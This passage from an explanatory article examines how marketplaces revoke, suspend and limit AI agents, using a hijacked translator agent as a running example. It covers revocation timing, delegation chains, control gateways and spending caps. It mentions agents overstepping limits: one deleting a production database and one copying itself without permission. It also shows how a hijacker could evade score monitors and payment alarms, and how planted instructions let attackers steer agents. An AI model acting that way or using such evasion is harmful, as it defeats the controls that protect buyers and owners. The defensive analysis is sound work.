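Whether that would have been worth it depends on how dangerous the flaw was, which people disagreed about. DigiCert described the risk as a random value accidentally matching a real domain name, and considered the odds practically negligible. A commenter on Rowley's first report replied that the underscore protects against a different risk. Some services let anyone create a subdomain but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a user of such a service might have obtained a certificate for a domain that belonged to the service.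 On this view *p* was much higher. DigiCert had to estimate *p* and also had customers who wanted more time.

They also disagreed about when the 24 hours began. DigiCert counted from when it had the list of affected certificates, 20 hours after its preliminary report. A commenter insisted that the 24 hours start when the certificate authority learns of the problem. For a hijacked P at full authority, 20 uncounted hours would cost buyers $4,000, so a marketplace should specify in its rules which event starts the clock.

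DigiCert had already reported in May 2024 that it would miss a five-day deadline for revoking another group of certificates. The team that decides which certificate authorities Google Chrome trusts said it was concerned that late revocation was becoming routine. It accepted that customers faced real difficulties this time, but said it had no power to grant exceptions.

### What has changed since

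The CA/Browser Forum (2025) has since voted to require every certificate authority to keep a plan for mass revocations and test it each year. The plan must state when it applies, how staff will reach customers, who does what, and which steps are automatic.

Having a plan for mass revocation doesn't guarantee that certificates will be revoked quickly. In October 2025, the Chinese certificate authority SHECA reported a delay in revoking 6,920 certificates, of which 1,391 were still valid, although it had such a plan and said it was following it.

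Quick replacement may matter more. DigiCert blamed its delay mainly on customers who still replaced certificates by hand, although some with automated systems also missed the 24-hour deadline. In April 2026, SSL.com revoked a group of certificates because its domain checks had deviated from the rules, with no sign of an attack. An automated system had issued all of them, and customers could get new ones immediately, according to the company's *Compliance Update* (2026). For P's customers, the equivalent would be a second agent that already has their glossary and can take over within minutes.

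### The phased removal of Entrust

In late June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting the certificate authority Entrust, citing "a pattern of compliance failures" and a lack of measurable progress. Many of those failures were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

When Chrome phased out Entrust, it kept accepting certificates issued before a cutoff date until they expired, and rejected later ones by default. This is a version of cutting authority first, since Entrust could create no new risk for Chrome's users, and website owners had time to switch issuers. This was reasonable because the complaint was about poor compliance and nobody was treating the existing certificates as forgeries.

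A marketplace could do the same with P by letting it finish old jobs but not start new ones. Someone other than P would have to record when each job began, or a dishonest owner of P could backdate new work. If P is hijacked, its old jobs are no safer than new ones.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A five-day delay may be tolerable when a certificate has a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. But if a hijacker is ruining every job, leaving P at full authority for five days would cost buyers $24,000. The Forum's rules also allow five days to revoke a misused certificate, whereas misuse by an agent is usually the best reason to stop it immediately.

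Certificates also provide no evidence of how well temporary suspension works, because version 2.1.4 of the rules forbids authorities to list a certificate as suspended. An authority can't block a certificate for an hour while it investigates and then restore it. Once revoked, a certificate stays on the revocation list at least until it expires. An agent marketplace can suspend and restore agents as it likes, so it should be less reluctant to act on a suspicion.

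Agents are harder to replace than certificates in one respect. Any valid certificate does the same job as another, but a new translator may be worse than P was before the hijack. Enforcement is also harder, because a few browser makers can ruin a certificate authority that keeps missing deadlines, as happened to Entrust. Nobody has comparable power on an open system such as ERC-8004, where each marketplace applies its own rules.

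### Appeals

Immediate suspension is hard on an innocent owner. P earns its owner $80 an hour after costs, so a day's wrongful suspension costs him $1,920. If P really is hijacked, each hour of suspension saves buyers $200. Leaving aside the inconvenience to customers, suspension is worthwhile when

*p* × $200 > (1 − *p*) × $80

which means when *p* is above about 29%. Below that, it is better to restrict P than to stop it completely.

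The harm from a mistaken suspension also depends on how long the appeal takes. Certificate authorities have 24 hours to report their first findings, but for an agent as busy as P, an answer within an hour or two would be fairer. The owner needs to see the reports against P, and the reviewer needs to see the disputed translations. The reviewer should also be someone who didn't order the suspension.

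None of this works if the marketplace can't reach the owner. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that only the person or institution behind an agent can be punished, so records have to lead back to whoever authorised the action. An appeal also needs an owner who can receive the accusation and answer it. DigiCert's unread emails suggest that the marketplace should test its contact details before it needs them.

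### Reinstatement

Before reinstating P, the marketplace should ask what went wrong and whether the owner has fixed it. A run of good jobs isn't enough. If the attacker planted instructions in P's memory, for example, restarting P with the same memory brings them back. The owner may also have to replace P's keys and check which tools P can use. Automatic release after 15 minutes, as in one of Microsoft's drafts, leaves no time for any of this.

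The correct score depends on the cause. If the reports were false, the marketplace should delete them and restore P's old score of 0.990. If P was really hijacked, the failures were real, and buyers have a right to know about them. But a score of 0.795 would exclude P from every buyer who requires 0.8, even after a perfect repair.

The marketplace could leave the failures on record and let P return on trial with limited authority. Suppose P may handle $100 in total until buyers have confirmed ten good jobs. If the repair has failed, the hijacker can take at most $100 during the trial. If the marketplace had restored P's old score and full authority, he could have taken $220 before the score fell below 0.8 again. He can still do ten honest jobs and steal more once the limit rises, so the trial can't replace a proper investigation.

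An owner whose agent has retired for good can register another one. The new agent's entry should point to the old one, since otherwise the owner could use retirement to reset the agent's identity.

### When there is no clear trigger

Some agents get worse so slowly that no single event justifies revocation. As in the on-off attack, P could fail one job in six and still keep a score of 0.8. A monitor that compares the last hour with the last 30 days may also miss the decline, because the bad work gradually becomes part of the 30-day record. It is safer to compare P's current performance with its performance when the marketplace last approved it.

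The marketplace can also create a trigger by making approval expire. If P fails one time in six, it costs buyers at most $5,600 between weekly reviews and $24,000 between reviews 30 days apart. Web certificates also expire, and their maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. By then, certificate authorities will have to check again who controls a domain before issuing a certificate if their last check is more than ten days old.

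An owner's situation may also change while the agent stays the same. Bucci and colleagues point out that ordinary revocation works for a definite event, such as an employee leaving, but not for an owner who is slowly losing the ability to manage his affairs. He may never request revocation, and his agent will keep following his last instructions. Their draft distinguishes owners who are fully present, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. An impaired owner's agent could do only what he had approved in advance for that situation, and new instructions would have to wait. If he stopped responding altogether, control would pass to someone he had named.

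The draft proposes inferring these states from signs such as how quickly the owner responds and whether his behaviour has changed, but it leaves open who would judge. This is a serious gap, because a relative or a thief could gain control of the agent by having its owner declared impaired.

A task can also end while the agent's credentials remain valid. The agent then passes every check and keeps working for a purpose that no longer exists, which Bucci and colleagues call "ghost execution". They want each service to confirm the agent's current authority before every action and to refuse if it can't. But if an agent orders a patient's medicine, stopping it because a server is down could do more harm than letting it continue. The draft allows exceptions for such cases, as long as the designer has planned and justified them beforehand.

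## How long a revoked agent can keep acting

P may keep acting for a while after a marketplace revokes it, even without a grace period. Some services will still accept its old permission, the notice takes time to reach them, and P may have passed part of its authority to other agents. This delay is the propagation time in the formula for P's losses, which is half an hour in the running example. Its actual length depends on how relying parties find out that a permission has ended.

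### Why old permissions still work

When P opens a client's document store, it typically presents an access token, a signed credential with an expiry time. The store can check the signature without contacting the marketplace that issued the token, so the check is fast and works even when the marketplace's server is down. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the marketplace has since revoked P's access.

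*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares tokens to the copies of data that each processor core keeps in its own small memory. When one core changes a value, the others must discard their copies, or they will keep calculating with the old value. A token is likewise a copy of a permission that was correct when the marketplace issued it. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, borrows methods from processor design to limit what an agent can do with an outdated token. The paper is a preprint and tests these methods only in simulation.

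A delay in revocation matters more for agents than for people because agents act faster. If a token keeps working for a minute after it is revoked, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

### Four methods and their bounds

The issuer can push a revocation message to everyone who holds or accepts the token. A revoked agent can then keep acting only until the message arrives, but the message can't reach a service that is offline.

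The agent's software or the service can check with the issuer at regular intervals whether the token is still valid, instead of waiting for a revocation message. Parakhin calls this "check-on-use", although the simulation runs the checks at fixed intervals rather than before every use.

A third method gives the token a time to live, after which it stops working unless the issuer renews it. The issuer revokes an agent by refusing to renew its token, which requires no messages.

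The fourth method limits operations instead of time. A token allows a fixed number of operations, *n*, after which the agent needs a new approval. If the agent has used *k* of them when the issuer revokes the agent, it can carry out at most *n* − *k* more, however fast it works.

The table gives the bound for each method and two examples. The sales agent comes from Parakhin's simulation. The settings for P are a message that takes three minutes, a check every 30 minutes with an instant answer, a token that lasts one hour, and a budget of five jobs.

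| Method | Most operations after revocation | Sales agent | P at its usual pace | P working ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to all holders | speed × message delay | 500 | 1 job, $10 | 10 jobs, $100 |
| Regular checks | speed × (message delay + time between checks) | 2,400 | 10 jobs, $100 | 100 jobs, $1,000 |
| Time to live | speed × time to live | 6,000 | 20 jobs, $200 | 200 jobs, $2,000 |
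| Operation budget | *n* | 50 | 5 jobs, $50 | 5 jobs, $50 |

These are worst cases. If the marketplace revokes P at a random moment, an hourly token has half an hour left on average, enough for ten jobs. A five-job budget has three jobs left on average.

### What the simulation found

Parakhin's simulator advances in steps called ticks, and a tick can stand for any length of time. It ran each of the four methods ten times in each of three scenarios, for 120 runs.

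The sales agent copies customer records at 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revokes it at the start. Messages take 5 ticks, checks come every 23 ticks, the token lasts 60 ticks and the budget is 50 operations. All ten runs gave the same result because nothing in this scenario is random. The results show that the program follows the formulas, but they are little evidence of how real systems behave. For regular checks, the result matches the formula only if the formula uses a message delay of one tick. With the scenario's five-tick delay, the bound would be 2,800 operations instead of 2,400.

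The ratio between 6,000 and 50 also depends on the chosen settings. A token that lasted half a tick would have allowed only 50 operations, and a budget of 6,000 would have allowed as many as the 60-tick token. The budget's advantage is that its limit stays the same when the agent speeds up.

In the second scenario, an agent suddenly started performing 12 operations per tick. A monitor detected the change, lowered the agent's trust score and automatically revoked the agent. The agent then carried out an average of 16.0 unauthorised operations when it had a budget of 100 operations, and 2,950.8 when it had a token with a time to live instead. But that token was set to last 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so the token never expired. With the sales agent's 60-tick token, the maximum would have been 720 unauthorised operations.

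Regular checks did best in this scenario, with 10.8 operations, against 108 for the push. The push message took ten ticks, while the next check came about two ticks after the revocation. That was partly luck, since the checks were ten ticks apart.

The remaining scenario is a bank with ten slow agents in a three-level chain, each acting in about half of all ticks. On average, 14.9 unauthorised operations got through with the push, 29.9 with the time to live, 32.3 with the budget and 35.3 with the regular checks. The budget of 60 operations was a weak limit because an agent needed about 120 ticks to use it up. The token also lasted 120 ticks, but it apparently had only 20 left when the revocation came at tick 100.

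If an agent does one job a week, a budget of five jobs would let it work for five weeks after its revocation, while a one-hour token would allow one job at most. It is therefore safer for a token to expire after five jobs or one hour, whichever comes first.

### Who keeps the count

An operation budget works only if the agent can't bypass the count. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent stores the count in its own state, and a real hijacker would ignore it, so the services that receive the requests have to keep the count instead.

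This is easy when one service receives everything. But P has 20 buyers, and the budget has to cover them all together, like the spending limit during a grace period. The buyers therefore need a shared counter that they contact before every job, which means losing the main advantage of a signed token, that they can check it on their own. The marketplace could instead give P a separate budget for each buyer, but P would need a new approval whenever work came from a different buyer than expected.

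Parakhin's bound also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with a budget of 50 operations for reading files and another 50 for sending emails can carry out 100 in total.

Renewals add little overhead. An agent with a budget of 50 contacts the issuer once every 50 operations, and P would contact it four times an hour with a budget of five. Parakhin recommends operation budgets for any agent that performs more than about ten operations a second, although none of the scenarios tests that cutoff.

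More seriously, one operation can be disastrous. A hijacker with five operations left will choose the five that do the most harm. Parakhin mentions the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database. A deletion may take only one command, so a budget of 50 operations would not prevent it. The $50 bound in P's case assumes that every job is worth $10 and leaves out stolen data.

### A broker that approves each action

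A stricter design allows each approval to be used only once and has someone other than the agent carry out the action. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. An agent cannot open a firewall port itself, for example. It proposes the change to an admission service, which signs a certificate for that one change. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate, makes the change and records the result. The broker stores each certificate's number in a shared database so nobody can reuse a certificate.

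The system uses a single counter to revoke certificates. Every certificate contains the counter's value at signing, and the broker rejects any certificate whose value is out of date. An operator revokes pending certificates by moving the counter forward. The broker fetches the current value every five seconds.

He and Yu measured how long it took from a change in the counter until the broker rejected every request. The mean was 2.6 seconds and the maximum was 5.2. This is close to what five-second polling would produce, since a change comes on average halfway between two polls. In 5.2 seconds, P would finish at most one job, while an agent sending 100 requests a second could send 520.

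The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. It spent most of that time looking up the target's current state and creating temporary credentials. Nobody would notice either delay in a translation job that takes three minutes.

Advancing the single counter revokes an agent quickly, but as described, it also cancels every other outstanding certificate, so honest agents have to apply again. That may be right in an emergency, but a marketplace that revokes agents every day would need a separate counter for each agent.

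The 5.2 seconds also apply only to actions the broker hasn't started. To carry out an action, the broker creates a temporary credential that lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon allows. A leaked credential would keep working until it expired, whatever happened to the counter. He and Yu limit the harm by restricting each credential to the approved action and target.

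The design works only if the agent can make changes solely through the broker. An agent that keeps an old administrator password can bypass it.

### When the approving service is out of reach

All four methods eventually need contact with the issuer, which a network failure can prevent. The relying party must then either keep accepting old permissions or refuse everything.

He and Yu's broker keeps a copy of the counter that expires after five seconds. If the broker has lost contact with the revocation service when the copy expires, it rejects all requests until the connection returns. In 1,000 simulated cases of lost contact, it let no requests through after the copy expired. An attacker therefore can't keep a revoked certificate working by blocking the connection, but can still block it to stop every agent's work. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker is a single point of failure. They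 suggest a separate emergency procedure in which a human operator signs for a change, using credentials that no agent can reach.

P earns its owner $80 an hour after costs. If a marketplace has 1,000 agents like P, refusing old permissions during an hour without approvals costs their owners $80,000. Accepting them for that hour costs buyers $200 if one of the agents is hijacked. On these numbers, it would be better to keep working through an accidental failure. The calculation changes if an attacker causes the failure, because he will time it for when he controls many agents or is about to take something valuable.

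The time to live sets both how long a revoked agent can keep acting and how long honest agents can work during a failure, so a marketplace can't shorten one without shortening the other. A one-hour token lets P keep working through an outage of up to an hour, and a budget of five jobs lets it work for 15 minutes. The marketplace can choose different values for different work. For example, it might accept an hour-old permission for reading a glossary but require a fresh one for payments.

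### Revocation lists and very short credentials

These methods assume that a relying party knows whom to ask. On an open network, agents come from many companies, each with its own credentials. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index called NANDA for such a network. A client looks up an agent's name and receives a small signed record, which points to a longer document with the agent's abilities, addresses and credentials. Each issuer publishes a list of the credentials it has revoked, and clients check the list when they deal with an agent.

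Raskar and colleagues say that credentials lasting less than five minutes allow revocation in under a second. A short lifetime isn't enough for this, because a client that relies on expiry may accept a revoked credential for almost five minutes, long enough for P to finish two jobs. For revocation to take effect in under a second, the client must check the issuer's list at the time of the transaction, and the issuer must already have updated it. Since a stored copy of the list can be out of date, Raskar and colleagues advise clients to keep copies for less time than the lifetime of the shortest-lived credential they depend on.

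They report no measurement of how fast revocation works and leave the formal revocation protocol to future work. Short credential lifetimes also put a heavy load on issuers. If a million agents renew their credentials every five minutes, the issuers must handle more than 3,300 renewals a second, and an agent whose issuer fails will have to stop working within five minutes.

### Warnings from other relying parties

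An issuer can revoke an agent only after learning that something is wrong, and a buyer may notice first. *ERC-8259*, a draft that a developer posted for comment under the name ibonon, proposes a shared threat registry on a blockchain. Anyone with permission to report could assign an agent a threat level from 0 (benign) to 4 (confirmed malicious). Programs on the same blockchain would look up this level and a reputation score from 0 to 1000 each time an agent tried to act. A warning would take effect everywhere on that blockchain as soon as it was recorded.

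Under the draft's rule, an agent with a score above 700 and a threat level of 0 or 1 may go ahead. An agent with a score between 300 and 700 gets restricted access. An agent is rejected if its score is below 300 or its threat level is at least 3.

The rule may not cover the first sign of a hijack. If P has a score of 990 and someone reports a suspicious pattern, which is level 2, P meets none of the three conditions. A program would need its own rule for whether to let P continue.

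Each blockchain would have its own registry, and the draft leaves synchronisation between registries to a later extension. Until then, an agent marked as malicious in one registry could keep acting on another blockchain.

A shared registry also makes false accusations more powerful. A single false report at level 3 would stop P completely, whatever its score, whereas a competitor needed 22 false reports to bring that score below 0.8 with a forgetting factor of 0.99. The draft lists false reporting as a risk, and the remedies under discussion include requiring several signatures, taking a deposit from reporters and limiting how much a record can change in a given period. Some of these would also slow down true warnings. For example, a 15-minute wait for signatures would give P's hijacker time for another five jobs.

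### Revocation down a delegation chain

P could pass long contracts to a sub-agent that translates tables and another that checks legal terms, and give each its own token. When the marketplace revokes P, those tokens have to stop working too.

Expiry alone can take a long time to stop such a delegation chain. Suppose every token lasts an hour and every agent can issue new ones. Just before its own token expires, P can give a sub-agent a fresh one, and that sub-agent can do the same for another. The third agent can then work for almost three hours after P's revocation. Requiring that no token expire later than the one used to issue it brings the limit back to one hour. Sub-agents' jobs should likewise count against P's budget. Otherwise, if P has five jobs left and gives each of three sub-agents a new budget of five, the four agents can do 20 jobs between them.

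Pushing a message down the chain is difficult when the issuer doesn't know who is in it. Some token formats let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer, which leaves no central record of the copies. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, as calling revocation across such chains "largely unsolved". Parakhin's design keeps a central registry of delegations so the issuer can notify every agent below the revoked one.

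In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach in AULA, a combined legal and technical system they are developing. Revoking an agent invalidates every credential derived from that agent's credential, and the system pushes a revocation notice to other organisations. If the agent has copied itself without permission, the copy has no credential of its own, so organisations that admit only registered agents would turn it away. But if the copy presents a duplicate of the original agent's credential, it can pass until the notice arrives or the credential expires.

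### When the work has already started

Cancelling every token may still not stop actions the agent has already scheduled. Suppose that at 2:50 P asks a payment service to send $300 to a supplier at midnight. The service checks P's token and queues the payment. At 3:00 the marketplace revokes P, P's software confirms that it has stopped, and its process ends. The service may still make the payment at midnight because it already checked the token at 2:50.

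Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why a revoked agent may keep acting even when its shutdown appears to have succeeded. Under two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for communication between agents, cancellation is a request that the other side tries to honour. Revoking a token stops only new uses of that token. When a process ends, other processes may still be running, and a message may already be on its way to another company.

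They call their goal "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, here the marketplace's permission for P, and quiescence means that no new action can result from it.

The procedure starts with a cut, an entry in a central record that retires the grant. From then on, nobody can issue new authority under it. Next, every service that could act on the old grant sets up a fence, a rule at its last authorisation check that blocks anything based on that grant. Finally, the services account for every message they sent one another under the grant. Each message must have led to accepted work, been refused, or expired.

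A fence stops the midnight payment if the payment service checks authority again before it sends the money. If the service made its final decision at 2:50, the money will still go out, and the method requires the service to provide a receipt so that the payment doesn't come as a surprise. The procedure does not reverse actions or recall a bad translation that a buyer has already passed on.

A sub-agent may also be working for another customer. If the agent that checks legal terms has a separate grant from that customer, shutting it down because of P would harm that customer. Zhu and Wang let the agent continue only after it has explicitly moved its remaining work to the other grant, which must be sufficient on its own. Otherwise the agent could keep using P's authority under the other customer's name.

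The result is one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every service has set up its fence and accounted for its work. "Not quiescent" means someone has found an action or message that is still live. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, perhaps because a service doesn't reveal what is in its queue. An indeterminate verdict never becomes quiescent just because time has passed. A marketplace that gets this verdict for P has good reason to keep the owner's stake locked and to warn buyers that something may still happen.

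Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 prepared cases. In the two cases with only a cancellation, and in one with a cut but no fence, the prototype accepted a late action that P's equivalent had already scheduled. In the two cases with both a cut and a fence, it refused the same action. It also refused the action after a restart and when a process with outdated information tried to carry it out. In the two cases with missing evidence, the verdict was indeterminate. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

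The tests used no outside services, so they show that the logic works but not that a real payment company would install a fence or let others inspect its queue. The guarantee also covers only services listed in advance, so a quiescent verdict could be wrong if P has used an unlisted one.

### When the owner is still legally bound

An owner may also still have obligations after revoking an agent's permission. In common law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, who can withdraw the agent's actual authority at any time. But under the doctrine of apparent authority, an outsider may be able to hold the principal to a deal made with the agent if the principal's behavior gave the outsider good reason to believe the authority still existed.

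Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A man had presented someone to a trader as his agent and then became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. The trader didn't know this, and the court held the man liable for what the agent later bought from him.

Suppose P's owner has told a dictionary publisher that P may buy glossaries on his account. The owner revokes P at noon, and at 12:20 P orders a glossary for $500. If the publisher hasn't heard about the revocation, the owner may have to pay. A marketplace rule that limits P to five more translation jobs doesn't help him, because it doesn't cover purchases.

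It is uncertain how far the rule applies to software. An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, and a court might treat an order from a hijacker differently from one P placed by mistake. Still, an owner can't count on blaming the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

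After revoking an agent's authority, the owner's best protection is to make sure the companies it deals with know. An AI agent may deal with thousands of companies in a day, too many for the owner to write to individually. Blycha and colleagues propose that contracts require the other party to check an agent's credential before each transaction, and treat a recorded revocation as notice. A company that skipped the check would then find it hard to argue that its reliance on the agent was reasonable. If the notice didn't arrive, the credential's expiry date would still limit how long the company could rely on it. The system would also record when the owner withdrew the authority and when each company's software received the notice, which would help to settle who should bear a loss that occurred between those times.

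They propose this for their own system and have not yet tested it. It also works best between parties that have signed such a contract. For everyone else, legislation would determine whether an entry in a public registry counts as notice.

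## Limits on what one agent can damage

A marketplace can revoke P only after someone notices a problem. Until then, the harm depends on P's blast radius, which is everything a compromised agent could damage with the access and trust it holds. Limits on access and money shrink the blast radius in advance, so they help even if nobody notices the hijack.

### Why limits have to hold when the score is wrong

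P has a score of 0.990 when the hijack begins, and the hijacker can keep it above 0.8 with fake reports. If P's limits depended only on its score, they would stay loose during the hijack, when buyers most need protection. A marketplace therefore needs a cap that applies even to an agent with a perfect record.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a preprint on security in chains of agents, makes a similar argument about access. An attacker may be able to trick an agent into leaking documents if the agent can send external email, but an agent with no way to send anything outside can't leak them, whatever text the attacker plants.

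The limit also has to be enforced outside the agent. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only more text for the model to read, and text planted by an attacker can override it. Muruaga puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the rules and a record of the agent's actions, and refuses any action that breaks the rules. Like He and Yu's broker, it works only if the agent has no other route to the tools.

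Who can run such a gateway depends on where the agent works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. A company can impose a limit on all of its own agents, and a marketplace on its members. On an open network, each buyer can limit only its own dealings with P, so the total limit on P is the sum of its buyers' limits.

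### Narrow permissions and isolation

P needs to read one contract and write one translation at a time. If its permission covers only that contract and ends with the job, a hijacker can steal only one contract at a time instead of hundreds at once. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such temporary permissions for high-stakes work. They also want permissions to specify the allowed operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, and not just the database. When P hires a sub-agent, it should pass on only the permissions the sub-agent needs, and a separate rule should determine which permissions P may pass on.

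Some actions are dangerous only in combination. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send outside email, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. Muruaga's gateway keeps a list of forbidden combinations and checks each new action against everything the agent has done in the session. It would normally block P from doing its job, which is to read contracts and email translations to clients. The design allows an exception when the declared task includes both kinds of action, but P's hijacker could then email a contract to himself unless the operator also restricted the recipients.

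Isolation means running the agent in an environment that contains only what the job requires, without other customers' files or an open internet connection. Tomašev and colleagues suggest hardware-protected environments in which a client can confirm that the agent's code is unmodified before sending it any data. This check would not detect a hijack through planted instructions, because such a hijack leaves the code unchanged.

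### Human approval

A person can check an action before it happens, which is most useful when nobody can undo it afterwards. Under Muruaga's rule, an action needs approval when

*w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × potential damage + *w*₃ × data sensitivity > θ

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses the weights and the threshold θ. The approval is valid once, for the exact action and details the person saw, so a hijacker can't get approval for a harmless email and use it to send a different one.

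Muruaga suggests setting θ so that fewer than 15% of actions need approval. If each of P's jobs involved one decision about whether to seek approval, 15% would still mean three requests an hour, or 72 a day. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many requests approve them without looking. P's operator would do better to require approval only for actions such as sending a contract to a new address, and let P deliver ordinary translations on its own, since another translator can redo a bad one.

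### Rate limits and exposure caps

A rate limit restricts how much an agent can do in a given time. A limit of $200 an hour would stop P's hijacker from working faster or taking bigger jobs, but he could still take $200 every hour until someone stopped him.

An exposure cap instead limits the total value of unconfirmed work. Suppose P's cap is $500. Each new job adds $10 to that total, and each job that a buyer confirms as good takes $10 off. After the hijack P does no more good jobs, so at most 50 bad ones fit under the cap. At P's usual pace, the hijacker reaches the cap in two and a half hours. If he works ten times as fast, he reaches it in 15 minutes, but he still can't take more than $500.

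If buyers report every failure immediately, a score with decay stops P sooner, after $220 in losses. But if they report only one failure in ten, the cap reduces their losses from $2,200 to $500.

This works only if failed jobs keep counting toward the total. If the marketplace removes a job as soon as a buyer reports it as bad, the hijacker can go on indefinitely. The marketplace also mustn't treat a buyer's silence as confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues describe a payment scheme that treats a job as successful unless the client objects within a set period. If that period were 24 hours and buyers didn't notice the bad translations, the hijacker could take another $500 every day.

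But a strict cap eventually stops honest agents too. If P fails 3% of its jobs by accident, it reaches 50 failures after about 1,670 jobs, or three and a half days of continuous work. The marketplace could stop counting a failure toward the cap once the owner refunds the buyer, since the buyer has then lost no money. Otherwise a person has to review the failures before P can continue.

The gateway also has to reserve the money before a job starts. Otherwise, if P has $490 outstanding and 20 buyers check the total at the same moment, each sees room for one more job, and P ends up with $690 outstanding.

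### Turning a score into authority

A marketplace can give reliable agents more freedom than newcomers, up to a fixed maximum. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a "policy engine" that makes these decisions. It keeps a separate record, or card, for each type of work and notes how rigorously each result was checked. The relevant card helps determine which jobs an agent gets, which data and tools it may use, how large a deposit it must post and how closely others check its work.

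In one example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits that experts reviewed, with an 85% success rate. The engine prefers the second agent and either rejects the first or demands a larger deposit.

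This is a sensible way to choose an auditor, but an agent that fails 15% of its audits still needs a limit on what it can access. The framework doesn't specify any amounts, and Chishti and colleagues have not tested it.

*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) proposes giving each agent that makes payments a score from 0 to 100. Code checks, successful transactions, consistent behaviour, time in service and a lack of anomalies each contribute a fifth of the basic score. Each successful payment then adds half a point, up to a total bonus of 30, and warning signs subtract points. The final score places the agent in one of five levels.

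Sharif's draft has little official standing. The current version dates from 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. Its header gives the standards track as the goal, but the Internet Engineering Task Force listed the March version as an individual submission not yet on any path to becoming a standard.

Sharif (2026) makes a broader proposal in *ATTP*, with the same spending limits but mostly longer waits between levels. Sharif published it in June and claimed that it superseded the March draft, but the August version kept the shorter waits.

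| Level | Score | Largest payment | Daily limit | Minimum wait to enter (payment draft) | Minimum wait to enter (ATTP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – | – |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | none | 24 hours |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days | 7 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days | 90 days |

The waits are meant to stop an agent from building trust with small payments and then stealing a large sum. They add up to 51 days in the payment draft and 128 in ATTP. The points alone would barely delay such an agent, because at one successful payment every three minutes it would earn the full bonus in three hours. ATTP also requires a total of 625 successful actions to reach L4, which would take only 31 hours at that pace.

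Authority should fall much faster than it rises. Under ATTP, a critical anomaly, meaning at least three warning signs at once, immediately moves an agent from L4 to L2 and cuts its daily limit from $200,000 to $500. Getting back to L4 takes at least 120 days. The payment draft has no such rule and relies on the score, which is capped at 100. An agent with a basic score of 90 and a bonus of 30 therefore scores 100. If it loses 20 points of bonus for a critical anomaly, its score stays at 100 until the basic score also falls.

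The daily limits hold even if the score is wrong, but they are high. In the March version, Sharif puts the worst loss before likely detection at one day's limit, or $200,000 for an L4 agent. If detection took three days, the loss could be three times as large, because the limit applies to any 24-hour period and does not depend on whether earlier payments turned out well.

The payment draft's alarms may not stop a careful thief before he reaches the spending limit. They go off when a payment is more than five times the agent's average, when the agent makes more than ten payments in a minute, or when three payments in an hour come close to the maximum size. Suppose he hijacks an L3 agent that works round the clock and usually pays $10 at a time. He can send $50 ten times a minute and reach the $5,000 limit in about ten minutes without setting off any of them. ATTP would probably catch him,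 because it compares both the size and the pace of payments with the agent's own history.

The payment draft requires a central trust authority to track daily spending, but it also requires that payments not depend on the authority being available. Under the draft, if the authority is offline, platforms should use stored trust for agents they already know. Without a shared count, each platform could let an L3 agent spend the full $5,000.

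### The blast radius of a delegation chain

Muruaga addresses what happens when agents pass authority to one another. The operator gives every resource a damage value between 0 and 1. Each agent has a list of resources it may touch and a damage budget, and the budget shrinks as agents act. For agent *i* in a chain, let *R*(*i*) be the resources on its list, *C*(*i*) its budget ceiling and *U*(*i*) the amount already used. Its maximal blast radius is the set

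*BR*(*i*) = *R*(*i*) ∩ { *r* : damage(*r*) ≤ *C*(*i*) − *U*(*i*) }

In words, an agent can reach a resource if the resource is on its list and the damage value fits within the remaining budget. The monotonicity theorem states that no agent in the chain can reach anything that the agent before it couldn't:

*BR*(*i*) ⊆ *BR*(*i* − 1)

The proof follows from the rules for delegation. An agent can pass on only resources from its own list, so the list can't grow. The ceiling can't rise from one agent to the next, and the next agent inherits the amount already used, so the remaining budget can't grow either. Any resource that fits the next agent's budget must therefore also fit the budget of the agent that delegated to it.

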